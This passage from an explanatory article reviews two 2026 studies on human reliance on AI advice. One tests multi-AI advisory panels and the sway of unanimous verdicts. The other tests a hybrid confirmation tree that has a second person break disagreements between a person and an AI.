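If a person is too easily swayed by one AI, another option is to show them several. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three tasks: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Each time, they recorded an answer before seeing any advice. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, and participants' first answers were right in 64%.

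Participants averaged 73.7% accuracy on the income task with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the typical participant scored 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs did not significantly affect accuracy in predicting reoffending, and five were not significantly better than one on any task. The gains from three AIs may simply reflect better advice, because the majority of three imperfect advisers is usually right more often than any one of them.

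Whether the AIs agreed with each other mattered more. The table shows how often participants with three AIs switched to the majority's answer when it differed from their own.

| Task | Gave up a right answer, AIs unanimous | Gave up a right answer, AIs split | Corrected a wrong answer, AIs unanimous | Corrected a wrong answer, AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
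| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

Unanimous panels made people much more likely both to correct their own mistakes and to change right answers to wrong ones. In the reoffending and dating tasks, participants switched to a unanimous panel's answer at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so seeing several opinions didn't help them judge whether the advice was good.

Giving more weight to a unanimous panel is sensible up to a point. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time, and a two-to-one majority is right 70% of the time. But these AIs had learned from the same 500 cases and could make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The matching verdicts on used cars had the same weakness.

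A dissenting AI can reduce this pressure. When all five AIs agreed, participants judging defendants switched to the AIs' answer in 67% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. When only four agreed, participants switched to the majority's answer in 38% of such cases. But a three-to-two split left people less confident without making them more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that nearly even splits are confusing, which may be why five AIs were no better than three.

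Another 88 people used panels of three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. They relied on the advice about as much as people who saw the plain panels, and were no more accurate. The pressure to agree evidently didn't depend on the AIs seeming human.

### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose replacing AI advice with a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides.

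Because nobody sees the AI's advice, nobody can defer to it or reject it out of prejudice. The AI's answer counts only as a vote. When there are only two possible answers, the final decision always matches at least one person's independent judgement.

The researchers tested the idea on ten existing data sets, which covered more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. They combined judgements people had made without AI into every possible pair of first and second person, and compared the results with decisions people had made with AI advice. The new arrangement did better in all ten data sets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

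The reason lies in how each arrangement settles disagreements. People who received the AI's advice mostly stuck with their first answer. They adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own right answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right. But they rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, probably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too.

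Applied to the imaginary person with 100 tissue samples, these rates give the following numbers of right answers.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Right in the end, AI as adviser | Right in the end, second person breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the machine | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| Only the person | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 79 |

The tiebreaker adds seven correct answers in cases where the machine was right and loses three in cases where the machine was wrong. The total is still slightly below the 80 the machine would score alone.

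In the real data, the new arrangement was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital whose AI made most of its mistakes on a rare and dangerous tumour might not accept that trade-off, even if average accuracy improved.

How well the arrangement works also depends on the second person's ability. Pairing people with a below-average tiebreaker gave worse results than giving them AI advice, while a strong tiebreaker gave much better results. When people judged alone whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right only 51% of the time, so a tiebreaker's decision was little better than chance. On that task, three versions of the adviser arrangement that included explanations or information about the AI's accuracy did better. Berger and colleagues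 suggest using senior experts as tiebreakers, since they would see only the disputed cases.

Keeping judgements separate doesn't protect against errors that the person and the machine share, including social prejudice. If a recruiter and a program both underrate women, they may both reject a good applicant, and the second person, who sees only disagreements, won't look at her application.

Berger and colleagues recombined old decisions instead of running a live trial. Real tiebreakers would know that every case they received was disputed, which might make them more careful or lead them to guess what the AI had said. The new arrangement also used more human labour, because it needed a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the data set. A fairer trial would give people with AI advice the same extra help, for example by letting a colleague review cases where they disagreed with the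 AI.
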